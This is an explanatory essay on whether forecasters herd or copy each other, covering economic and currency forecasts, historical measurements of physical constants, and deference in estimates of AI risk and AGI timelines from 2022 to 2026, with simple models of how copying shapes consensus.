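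Bernhardt and colleagues concluded that stock analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Clements (2015), in *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?*, applied the same test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters' predictions of annual growth and inflation. These forecasters also appeared to exaggerate their differences, except at the shortest horizon, where they tended to herd.

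*Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a European Central Bank working paper by Allayioti and Garratt, examined forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar from 1994 to 2024. One version of its herding test found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases, anti-herding in about 31% and herding in about 18%. The share of cases showing neither fell from 63% for forecasts one month ahead to 42% for those six months ahead.

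Allayioti and Garratt also tested whether forecasters above the consensus later lowered their forecasts and those below it raised them, as they would if they herded. This test indicated herding in 86% of cases, but only 44% when the researchers used an older consensus that forecasters could certainly have seen.

*Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2018) shows that random errors can make the same people seem to exaggerate their differences by one test and herd by another. Suppose Felix never looks at the consensus, but his forecasts differ from it only by a new random error each month. This month the consensus for the euro is $1.10 and he says $1.15. His forecast will probably turn out too high, so he seems to have exaggerated. Next month he makes a new error, and on average his forecast is back at $1.10, so he seems to have herded.

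In Clements's model, the size of the false result depends on how much of the gap between forecasters and the consensus is noise. If $V$ is the variance due to random errors and $D$ is the variance due to useful private information, the relationship between a forecaster's distance from the consensus and the later error has a slope of

$$-\frac{V}{D+V} .$$

If half the variance is noise, the slope is −0.5, which looks like strong anti-herding even though no forecaster has exaggerated. Clements also shows that the test based on revisions falsely indicates herding, even without noise, when it assumes forecasters know a consensus that doesn't exist yet. That could explain why Allayioti and Garratt found so much less herding with an older consensus.

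Their currency forecasts seem to contain a lot of noise. One month ahead, the average forecast's typical error was 30% to 53% larger than the error from assuming the exchange rate wouldn't change. Allayioti and Garratt conclude that forecasters differ mainly because of genuine differences of opinion and random error. Clements reached a similar conclusion about American economists' growth and inflation forecasts from 1981 to 2013, and found no support for herding.

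Noise could therefore account for most of the exaggeration that Clements reported in 2015. It can't easily account for the herding at the shortest horizon, because noise biases this test toward exaggeration. But forecasters who gave their own research too little weight for some other reason, such as caution, would produce the same result as herding.

If reputation were the main reason for herding, forecasters should herd less where nobody knows who made which forecast. The Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes individual answers without names, whereas Blue Chip names its contributors. Bordalo and colleagues found overreaction in both. Clements notes that anonymity may not change much, because economists may send the survey the same numbers they publish elsewhere under their own names. Jia, Keppo and Satopää also used surveys that conceal who gave each answer, and they estimated modest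 herding ($r = 0.19$).

### Do measurements of physical constants creep towards the truth?

In his 1974 speech *Cargo Cult Science*, the physicist Richard Feynman told a story about measurements of the electron's charge. Robert Millikan had measured it by watching charged drops of oil, but his figure was slightly too low because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, each later published measurement was a little higher than the last, until they settled at the right value. When physicists got a result far above Millikan's, he said, they looked for mistakes until they found a reason to reject it, but they checked less carefully when a result was close to his.

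If that happened, each new measurement was partly an unintentional copy of the last. With a copying weight of 80%, the published values after Millikan's 1.592 would have been about 1.594, 1.596, 1.597 and 1.598. The values physicists actually accepted did not follow this sequence.

| Year | Source | Electron charge ($10^{-19}$ coulombs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Millikan | 1.592 |
| 1929 | Raymond Birge's review of the constants | 1.591 |
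| 1941 | Birge's later review | 1.602 |
| 1973 | International recommended value | 1.602 |
| Today | Fixed by definition | 1.602 |

The accepted value stayed almost the same for twelve years, then rose nearly all the way in a single step between Birge's two reviews. During those years, physicists began measuring the electron's charge with X-rays, a method that didn't depend on the viscosity of air. The results disagreed with Millikan's, and new measurements of the viscosity explained why. Reviews combine many experiments, so the table could hide a few intermediate results from around 1930, but it doesn't show the long series of small steps that Feynman described. The pattern looks more like physicists relying on Millikan's value until an independent method contradicted it.

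Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared old published values with later, more accurate ones. The old values were wrong by more than their stated uncertainty far too often. The speed of light is an example. In 1926 Albert Michelson measured it at 299,796 km per second, about 4 km per second above today's value of 299,792. Several measurements over the next fifteen years came out lower and agreed closely with each other, and in 1941 Birge recommended 299,776, give or take 4. That was too low by four times the stated uncertainty. Around 1950 new methods gave results close to today's value, and the accepted figure rose sharply.

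The agreement in the 1930s may have come from the selective checking that Feynman described, or from similar equipment with similar faults. Either way, the accepted speed of light moved away from the truth before it jumped back. Predicting the next revision from momentum would have given the wrong direction for both constants, because each was revised downwards just before it jumped up.

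## Whose numbers do people rely on when they estimate AI risk?

Physicists eventually corrected their values for the electron's charge and the speed of light with new kinds of measurement, but nobody can measure the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. An estimate of that probability that people copy from one another could therefore stay wrong for much longer. So it matters where people get their estimates and whether they change them when they meet someone who disagrees.

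### Whom people say they follow

Users of two websites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, often discuss when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritize risks from AI. In October 2022, Sam Clarke asked users of both sites whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will become capable enough to transform the world. On these sites, "deferring" to someone usually means following their views. People who relied on their own independent impression could name themselves.

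*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports whom 91 people said they defer to on this question. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had written a report known as Bio Anchors, which uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train AI that transforms the world, and when somebody could afford it. Next came the AI timelines forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy. Each of them got at least about twice as many mentions as anyone further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third hardly changed the results.

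Clarke also grouped those who reason from similar assumptions. One cluster was Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's Bio Anchors report, and another was Yudkowsky and MIRI, the institute he co-founded. Someone who follows Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may therefore have little more evidence than someone who has only read Cotra's report.

Metaculus was well down the list, though Clarke had expected it to get more weight. Most of these respondents would therefore probably have given similar dates if they had never seen a community forecast. Metaculus may still have influenced them indirectly, if the people they follow look at it. A commenter on the survey pointed out that the research group Epoch gave more weight than these respondents did to Metaculus and to Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, and less to Cotra.

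The 91 respondents volunteered, and Clarke doubts that they represent even the forums' users. Clarke suggested that people who had worked out their own view were keener to respond because having one is "cool". A commenter added that respondents may have overstated their independence, since even in an anonymous survey people may not like admitting to themselves that they have no view of their own. The survey didn't define how much study makes an impression independent, and it collected rankings rather than weights. Its questions were also about when powerful AI will arrive, and people who follow Cotra on dates could follow somebody else on how dangerous AI will be.

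### Could most views come from ten people?

Clarke (2022) explained the reason for the survey when announcing it in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. Clarke suspected that few of the people who state a timeline have studied the question themselves. People may be treating each other's views as independent impressions when all the views come from the same ten people or so. Ten was only an example, and the argument applies equally to estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

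The number of sources matters less than how evenly people spread themselves among them. Suppose each member of a crowd copies one source, and a share $s_k$ of the crowd copies source $k$. If the sources are equally reliable and make independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the crowd's average has an error variance of $\sigma^2\sum_k s_k^2$. The effective number of independent forecasts is therefore

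$$\frac{1}{\sum_k s_k^2}.$$

A crowd that follows ten equally popular sources counts as ten independent forecasts, whether it has a hundred members or a million. If one source has 30% of the followers, another has 20%, two have 10% each and six have 5% each, the crowd counts as only about six. If the two most popular sources also took their number from the same report, it counts as 3.5.

Clarke expects people who don't notice this to double count and become too confident. Groups whose members mostly talk to each other could also settle on similar dates without good reason.

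One of the commenters had tried to trace such a belief. In 2018 more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. He asked a couple of those people, who gave the same answer and said the view came from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, so the dozen forecasts were worth about as much as one. About a year later Hassabis turned out to be right, so the people who had followed him were right too, though they couldn't have explained why.

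Asking for reasons as well as numbers doesn't always solve the problem. Another commenter argued that someone who hears technical reasons for expecting AI soon may believe they are judging the reasons when they are mainly trusting the speaker, who may have left out the counterarguments. Consulting specialists also has a drawback, because people tend to specialise in things they already believe are real or important. The commenter's example was that about 70% of philosophers of religion lean towards believing in God, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the same survey. People who study AI catastrophe may likewise have been more worried than average before they began.

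The survey only partly supports Clarke's worry. "Myself" was one of the two most common answers, which would be surprising if nearly everyone were copying others. But Clarke suspects that some of the less popular sources follow Cotra or one of the other leading names. If so, anyone who follows those sources is indirectly following the same few people.

### Has following others made forecasts too cautious?

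Kokotajlo has argued that copying pushed people's timelines too far into the future. A forum commenter had objected to his calling a forecast of 20 or more years "long", since Cotra's report had a median of about 35 years, and worried that presenting a shorter timeline as normal could itself start an information cascade. Kokotajlo agreed that cascades were a big problem but thought that without them, people in these communities would expect powerful AI sooner.

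Part of his evidence came from a poll in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, which he published in March 2021. "+12 OOMs" means twelve more orders of magnitude, or a trillion times more computing power. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine that computers had suddenly become that much faster in 2016. He describes five things researchers might have built, such as a game-playing program the size of a human brain and a simulated world in which intelligence evolves. Then he asks for the probability that at least one AI as momentous as the industrial revolution would have appeared by the end of 2020.

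Cotra's best guess corresponded to an answer of about 50% to this question. Kokotajlo calculates that someone who answers 80% should, other things being equal, expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of around 2050. His own independent impression was 99%, but he gave 90% as his all-things-considered view, partly out of respect for people who disagreed. The poll asked readers for their independent impressions, without adjusting for other people's views. According to Kokotajlo, these implied noticeably earlier dates than readers' all-things-considered views did.

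Kokotajlo called the poll result weak evidence, with good reason. The people who voted had chosen to read a long post about timelines, and had just seen five vivid descriptions of what the extra computing power could do. After talking to more people, he found several whose answer was below 80%, contrary to what the poll had led him to expect. He lowered his own answer from 90% to 80%.

People who reach an unusual answer alone should often move towards everyone else's, so a gap between their own view and the view they hold after considering other people's isn't a sign of error. When people who expect AI unusually soon make this adjustment, they move to later dates.

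Copying alone wouldn't keep a group's forecast too late forever. Suppose the group's independent impressions average 2040, the published average is 2060, and everyone forecasts the midpoint between the published average and their own impression. The next published average is 2050, followed by 2045 and 2042.5. The average follows the slow drift of the copying equation toward 2040. The forecast can stay late only if something keeps some people's views out of the average.

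Kokotajlo also argued that people who expected transformative AI within 15 years often kept quiet, or were evasive about their reasons, because they feared that explaining them would help somebody build it. The wider public also considered such views strange. If half of a group privately expect transformative AI in 2035 but say nothing, and the other half publish forecasts of 2060, the visible consensus is 2060, although the average of everyone's own estimates is about 2048. If the silent half then give that consensus as much weight as their own estimate, they move to about 2048, and their evidence never reaches anyone else.

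The same process can make forecasts too early. If alarming predictions attract more readers, or people who think AI is far away don't write about it, the visible consensus will be earlier than the average impression. Copying can make people too worried or too relaxed, depending on whose views are easiest to see.

### How much weight should Yudkowsky get?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried about the opposite error from Kokotajlo's. After Yudkowsky began saying publicly in 2022 that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, Garfinkel responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which argues that people were giving such estimates too much weight, either directly or by following others who did. He thought newcomers were especially at risk, since they might know the most famous names but not how much other researchers disagreed. Too high an estimate could lead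 them to neglect other dangers and make them needlessly anxious.

Garfinkel calls it reasonable to follow informed people, particularly for someone who hasn't yet spent much time on the arguments. If a person you respect has studied a subject for years and thinks disaster is very likely, that is evidence. He also says that Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else. But he claims that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has studied the subject for a long time.

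He bases this on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected revolutionary nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity. In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to write an AI that would then improve itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output would grow by a factor of $10^{20}$ in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, both of which have turned out to be essential.

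Garfinkel also criticises some of Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky recalls that in the early 2010s he put the chance of disaster at about 50%. Garfinkel thinks the case for expecting disaster had large gaps at that time, because it relied heavily on AI improving very suddenly.

The list of failed predictions is less damaging than it looks. Garfinkel says openly that he picked bad ones and that a complete record would look better. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes fifty predictions with 90% confidence will still be wrong about five times, and a critic could fill a post with those five. Yudkowsky was also very young when he made the clearest errors, and he has disowned his work from before 2003. But these weren't minor predictions, since two of them were about whether a new technology would soon transform or destroy the world, which Garfinkel considers the same kind of question as AI risk.

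Some readers accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but disagreed about how to treat his views. One reply was that his main value lies in his ideas, because the future could go wrong in so many ways that it helps to know which arguments a very original thinker takes seriously, even if his probabilities are too extreme. Another was that people should correct his estimates for overconfidence rather than give them less weight.

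These two ways of allowing for overconfidence can lead to quite different answers. Say that Leila puts the risk at 10% and reads an estimate of 99%. If she gives it little weight, say 10%, she moves to 19%. If she thinks its author is well informed but always exaggerates, she might first lower the 99% to 70% and then give that a weight of 30%, which moves her to 28%. Correcting the estimate makes sense if its author exaggerates by a predictable amount. Leila can't work out that amount, or how much weight to give the author, from a handful of hand-picked failures.

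After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that if he redid the post, he would leave out his general conclusion about Yudkowsky's estimates unless he argued for it in more detail. This doesn't undermine his more modest point that a famous person's certainty is weak evidence when other people who know the arguments as well are much less certain. It is also unclear how many people followed Yudkowsky that closely. He was only one of four names in the second group in Clarke's survey, although respondents might have given him more weight on the size of the risk than on its date.

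### A tournament where hardly anyone changed their mind

In the best-known case, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants looked at each other's forecasts for months without reaching close agreement. They should have converged if they were simply copying the numbers in front of them. The tournament's separate public survey produced the 1-in-15-million estimate.

It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams, where they could read each other's reasoning and argue. The institute rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Some long-term questions couldn't be scored until 2100, so for those it rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants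 would say.

In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) report that participants' views converged very little after they exchanged millions of words and thousands of forecasts. They disagreed most about AI. At the end, the AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

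The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same beliefs and update correctly can't keep disagreeing once they both know each other's current estimates, and know that they both know them. These forecasters may have started with different beliefs about how often predictions of technological disaster come true, so his result may not apply to them. Karger and colleagues still call the lack of convergence their most puzzling scientific result.

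Ignorance of what the others thought isn't a good explanation. The 20% of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave an even lower median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, 0.088%. But the experts who were best at this often gave far lower estimates than the other experts. They may have learned something from the superforecasters, or people with moderate views may find it easier to guess what others will say.

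The groups disagreed about timing too. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a survey after the tournament in which the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and the median expert gave 16%. The institute also entered some of each group's forecasts into Epoch's model for predicting when transformative AI will arrive, which produced 53% for the superforecasters and 65% for the experts. The two groups therefore seem to have disagreed less about the trends that go into the model than about whether those trends would lead to transformative AI. But the comparison understates their differences, because the inputs that didn't come from the tournament were the same for both.

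Timing explains only part of the disagreement about extinction. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that AI as capable as humans, or otherwise transformative, would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The 0.225% differs from the 0.38% because it comes from the later survey. Even with that assumption, the superforecasters were less worried than the experts were without it.

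### Did the participants really consider each other's views?

Some participants' accounts make the lack of convergence less surprising. One superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, wrote that the discussions lasted nearly three months but achieved little after the first couple of weeks. The organisers encouraged people to spread their attention over many of the tournament's 59 questions, which left few of them enough time to work out why they disagreed about AI. He found that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

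Others complained about a lack of effort. In one team, only about a third of the members joined the discussion. Another participant saw someone estimate that fewer than a hundred more people would ever live. People who ignored the arguments could not have been resisting them.

There were also signs of copying. One participant recalled that about an eighth of his team had imitated Joe Carlsmith's method with their own numbers. The method divides the path to an AI catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Four of the seven earlier risk estimates listed in the background material on AI were exactly 5%. Another participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that many people took the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% as the most pessimistic respectable opinion and didn't want to go above it.

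This could have pulled everyone's estimates towards 5% or 10%, making the experts less worried and the superforecasters more worried than they would otherwise have been. It can't explain why the two groups stayed far apart, since both had the same list.

An early result gave a small reason to think the superforecasters should have listened more to the experts. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, compared with the experts' $65 million. GPT-4, released in March 2023, seems to have cost around $60 million to train. But this is only one question, and forecasts of slow progress can be proved wrong sooner than forecasts of fast progress.

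### What happened when fewer people had more time

The institute later ran a smaller project, focused on AI, that avoided some of these problems. It brought together eleven sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were very concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading, discussing the question online and talking on video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the task, compared with 31 for the concerned group.

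At the start of the project, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants didn't attribute their changes to anything they had heard during the project.

Measured in log-odds, the concerned group moved 5% of the way towards the sceptics and the sceptics moved 3% of the way towards them, so neither side was much more open than the other. In percentage points, the concerned group moved a fifth of the way and the sceptics less than a thousandth, but that measure hides the fact that the sceptics raised their estimate by a fifth, from 0.10% to 0.12%. Participants in the experiments on advice typically moved about 30% of the way towards a stranger's estimate, although they were estimating quantities such as historical dates, on which few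 people have strong views.

The institute had picked participants because they disagreed. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the wider effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts. People with such firm opinions are probably harder to influence than most people who publish an estimate of AI risk, so the project tells us little about newcomers.

The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed more about the long term. When asked about the chance of severe harm to humanity, including extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, from AI over the next thousand years, the median sceptic said 30% and the median concerned participant said 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon such harm could happen.

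### Following one camp and resisting the other

People in a group can copy each other a great deal without the whole group converging. Suppose three people who are worried about AI have independent impressions of 10%, 20% and 30%, and three sceptics have impressions of 0%, 1% and 2%. If everyone gives their own camp's average a weight of 60% and ignores the other camp, the worried people say 16%, 20% and 24%, and the sceptics say 0.6%, 1% and 1.4%. The estimates within each camp are now much closer together, but the camp's average and median haven't changed, so comparing only the two medians would show no sign of copying.

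To generalise, let people give a weight $a$ to their own camp's current average, $b$ to the other camp's, and the rest to their own impression. Differences within a camp shrink to $1-a-b$ of their original size. If $D_0$ is the original gap between the camps' averages and $D$ the gap once forecasts have stopped changing, then $D = (a-b)D + (1-a-b)D_0$, and so

$$D = \frac{1-a-b}{1-a+b}\,D_0 .$$

| Weight on own camp | Weight on other camp | Differences left within each camp | Gap left between camps |
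|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 5% | 35% | 78% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 60% | −10% | 50% | 167% |

The tournament results rule out anything like the second row, in which people follow both camps equally. They are compatible with the first row, in which nobody copies, and the fourth, in which everyone copies their own camp.

The negative weight in the last row represents people who move away from the other side's view. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Clarke's post, called this "anti-deference". His example was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts that current methods can lead to human-level AI. People who worry about AI but don't respect Marcus may become even more certain that such AI is close after hearing his argument. This is usually a mistake, because a source you consider worthless shouldn't change your forecast.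 An exception is a critic who knows the subject well and has strong reasons to find a good objection, but offers a poor one.

About 42% of the experts in the tournament had also attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who knew each other might have copied each other's estimates before the tournament began. The experts might equally have joined the movement because they already believed AI was dangerous, or they might have read more of the same arguments than the superforecasters had. Any of these would make the experts more worried and more alike.

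Forecasters with good records can still disagree. In 2022 Samotsvety's members put the risk of an AI takeover this century at about 25%, whereas estimates from Metaculus were around 2% to 2.5%. The questions were worded differently, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

Another commenter on Clarke's post proposed an experiment to test whether people give more weight to estimates from their own side. Researchers would ask participants how probable a claim about AI is, show them another person's estimate, and then ask again. The other person could be an expert on the subject, a professor in a different field or a member of the public, from inside or outside effective altruism. Participants would be herding if they moved further towards the same number when it came from their own camp, and people in that camp had no better record on such questions.

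## Why did forecasts of advanced AI move together from 2023 to 2026?

Without an experiment of that kind, the best evidence comes from people who have published several dated forecasts of advanced AI. Between 2023 and 2026, most of them revised their forecasts in the same direction at about the same time, and twice they changed direction together.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a comparison from April 2026, follows fifteen forecasters: thirteen individuals, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself, which sells AI research and forecasting tools. All have said when they expect AI to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, or to reach a similar milestone. Many people call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

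| Period | Direction of most revisions | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | Earlier dates | A few, including Tamay Besiroglu |
| 2025 | Later dates | Benjamin Todd |
| January to April 2026 | Earlier dates | None among those who revised |

In 2025, the people who moved their forecasts to later dates included Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The Metaculus community forecast also moved later, although it can change just because different people are forecasting.

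The forecasts probably moved less uniformly than FutureSearch's chart shows. FutureSearch admits it is a stretch to say that some of the forecasters use the same definition of AGI. It also rounded the date of every forecast to one of four points, so a revision from January 2026 can appear under late 2025. It included only people with at least two precise forecasts, which may leave out those who reconsidered and kept their old date, since they had little reason to announce it. Three of the thirteen individuals had also written a well-known forecast together.

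Even so, chance is a poor explanation. If ten people revised their forecasts independently, and each was equally likely to move in either direction, all ten would move the same way about one time in 500.

FutureSearch adds that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, and treats a hunch about how other people will revise as a reason to revise now. That makes sense if the others know something the forecaster doesn't. Suppose Rosa expects AGI in 2036, then reads a test result that justifies moving her forecast to 2034, and does so. Five of her colleagues also move their forecasts two years earlier. If they were reacting to other results, she should move further, but if they had all read the same one, moving again would count it twice.

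### How one group revised its dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind that joint forecast, has explained its revisions in unusual detail. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might take over AI research and become superhuman during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still put more than half its probability after 2029. Readers who copied the year in the title as a best guess therefore ended up with an earlier date than the group's medians.

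The table shows Lifland's median for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Median | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2032 | The group's model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI did better than he expected on a test of research engineering |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of the model gave 2027 and 2028 for superhuman coding |
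| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence of AI slowing programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding than he expected |

Lifland's median date moved later by four years during 2025, but much of that shift came from changes to his group's model rather than from news about AI. His colleagues used the same model, so correcting it could move several people's dates at once.

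Outside the group, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave reasons that anybody could check. His *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of a human expert's work. Greenblatt had thought this might reach eight hours by August 2025. It didn't, and GPT-5 brought no very large jump. But the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, down from 185 days in 2024, so someone who had expected the 2024 pace to continue should have moved to earlier dates on the same figures.

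In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared events with their scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of 2027 would take 32 months, and the events it set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, newer data had raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

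In the spring of 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates for an "automated coder" much earlier. These are the dates by which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept up a fast trend on METR's tasks, and METR's updated measurements showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. They also pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

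Some of Kokotajlo's revision was a matter of judgement. He had thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered this to one year. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the lower requirement brings the date forward by $4 \times \log_2 3 \approx 6$ months, a third of his total revision.

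The group also openly followed others' forecasts by giving a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies thought automation was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do is some evidence for it.

### When following made a forecast more cautious

In August 2026 the group's dates moved only slightly. The group had added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that these programmers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, and that a twentyfold speed-up would correspond to an automated coder. The method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, so to reach an automated coder it has to go from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19 \approx 4.2$ doublings.

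Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling about every 3.6 months, which gave a total of 15 months. Kokotajlo instead assumed a doubling every five months, which gave 21, partly because his colleagues Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. Following them delayed his forecast date by up to six months in this calculation.

Kokotajlo was also struck that three methods gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three. The group acknowledged that it might have favoured inputs that confirmed its existing views, although it had tried not to look at the results while choosing.

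### One estimate that moved many forecasts

The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this sooner than his colleagues did, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably happen during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

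They named METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as the biggest single reason. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff for about eleven weeks. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026).

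METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also concerned tasks with clear answers.

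Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anyone who relies on the estimate is therefore mostly trusting METR's judgement of one company's records.

Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$). Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then kept only the simulated futures in which it did happen, and in half of those a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. The dates became later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

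Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But several used METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic, including its employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them, so a mistake in one of these sources could affect several methods at once.

A small error in estimating how much AI progress has sped up can also produce a large error in estimating how much more work researchers are doing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, points out that AI improves through both better software and more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and only software has sped up, software must be improving three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better software in turn requires both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally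 and only the researchers' work increases, tripling the speed of software progress requires $3^2 = 9$ times as much work from them.

In general, if overall progress is $A$ times as fast, researchers' work must have increased by a factor of $(2A-1)^2$. The table applies this to several possible values of $A$, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Work done by researchers |
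|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as much |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

Cotra's own estimate is about ten, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. If METR later lowered its estimate from 2 to 1.4, readers who use this reasoning would cut their estimate of AI's help by almost two-thirds, and they would probably all push back their dates for advanced AI at the same time.

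### How a larger panel moved

Most of the people in these examples know each other's work well. The Forecasting Research Institute has a much larger panel, and its *Introducing LEAP* describes the project as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

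| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages cover only people who answered both times, so the change can't come from new participants. But the panel was far less unanimous than FutureSearch's forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and the rest stayed within one level of their first answer.

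The panel's dates for AGI are also much later. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming AGI arrives this century. Under the question's demanding definition, AI must beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The question also asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as when it will exist. The institute hadn't asked this question before, so we can't tell from it whether the panel's dates moved earlier.

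The panel seemed to be behind on some of the evidence. The median expert expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. METR announced on 8 May that a new Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours.

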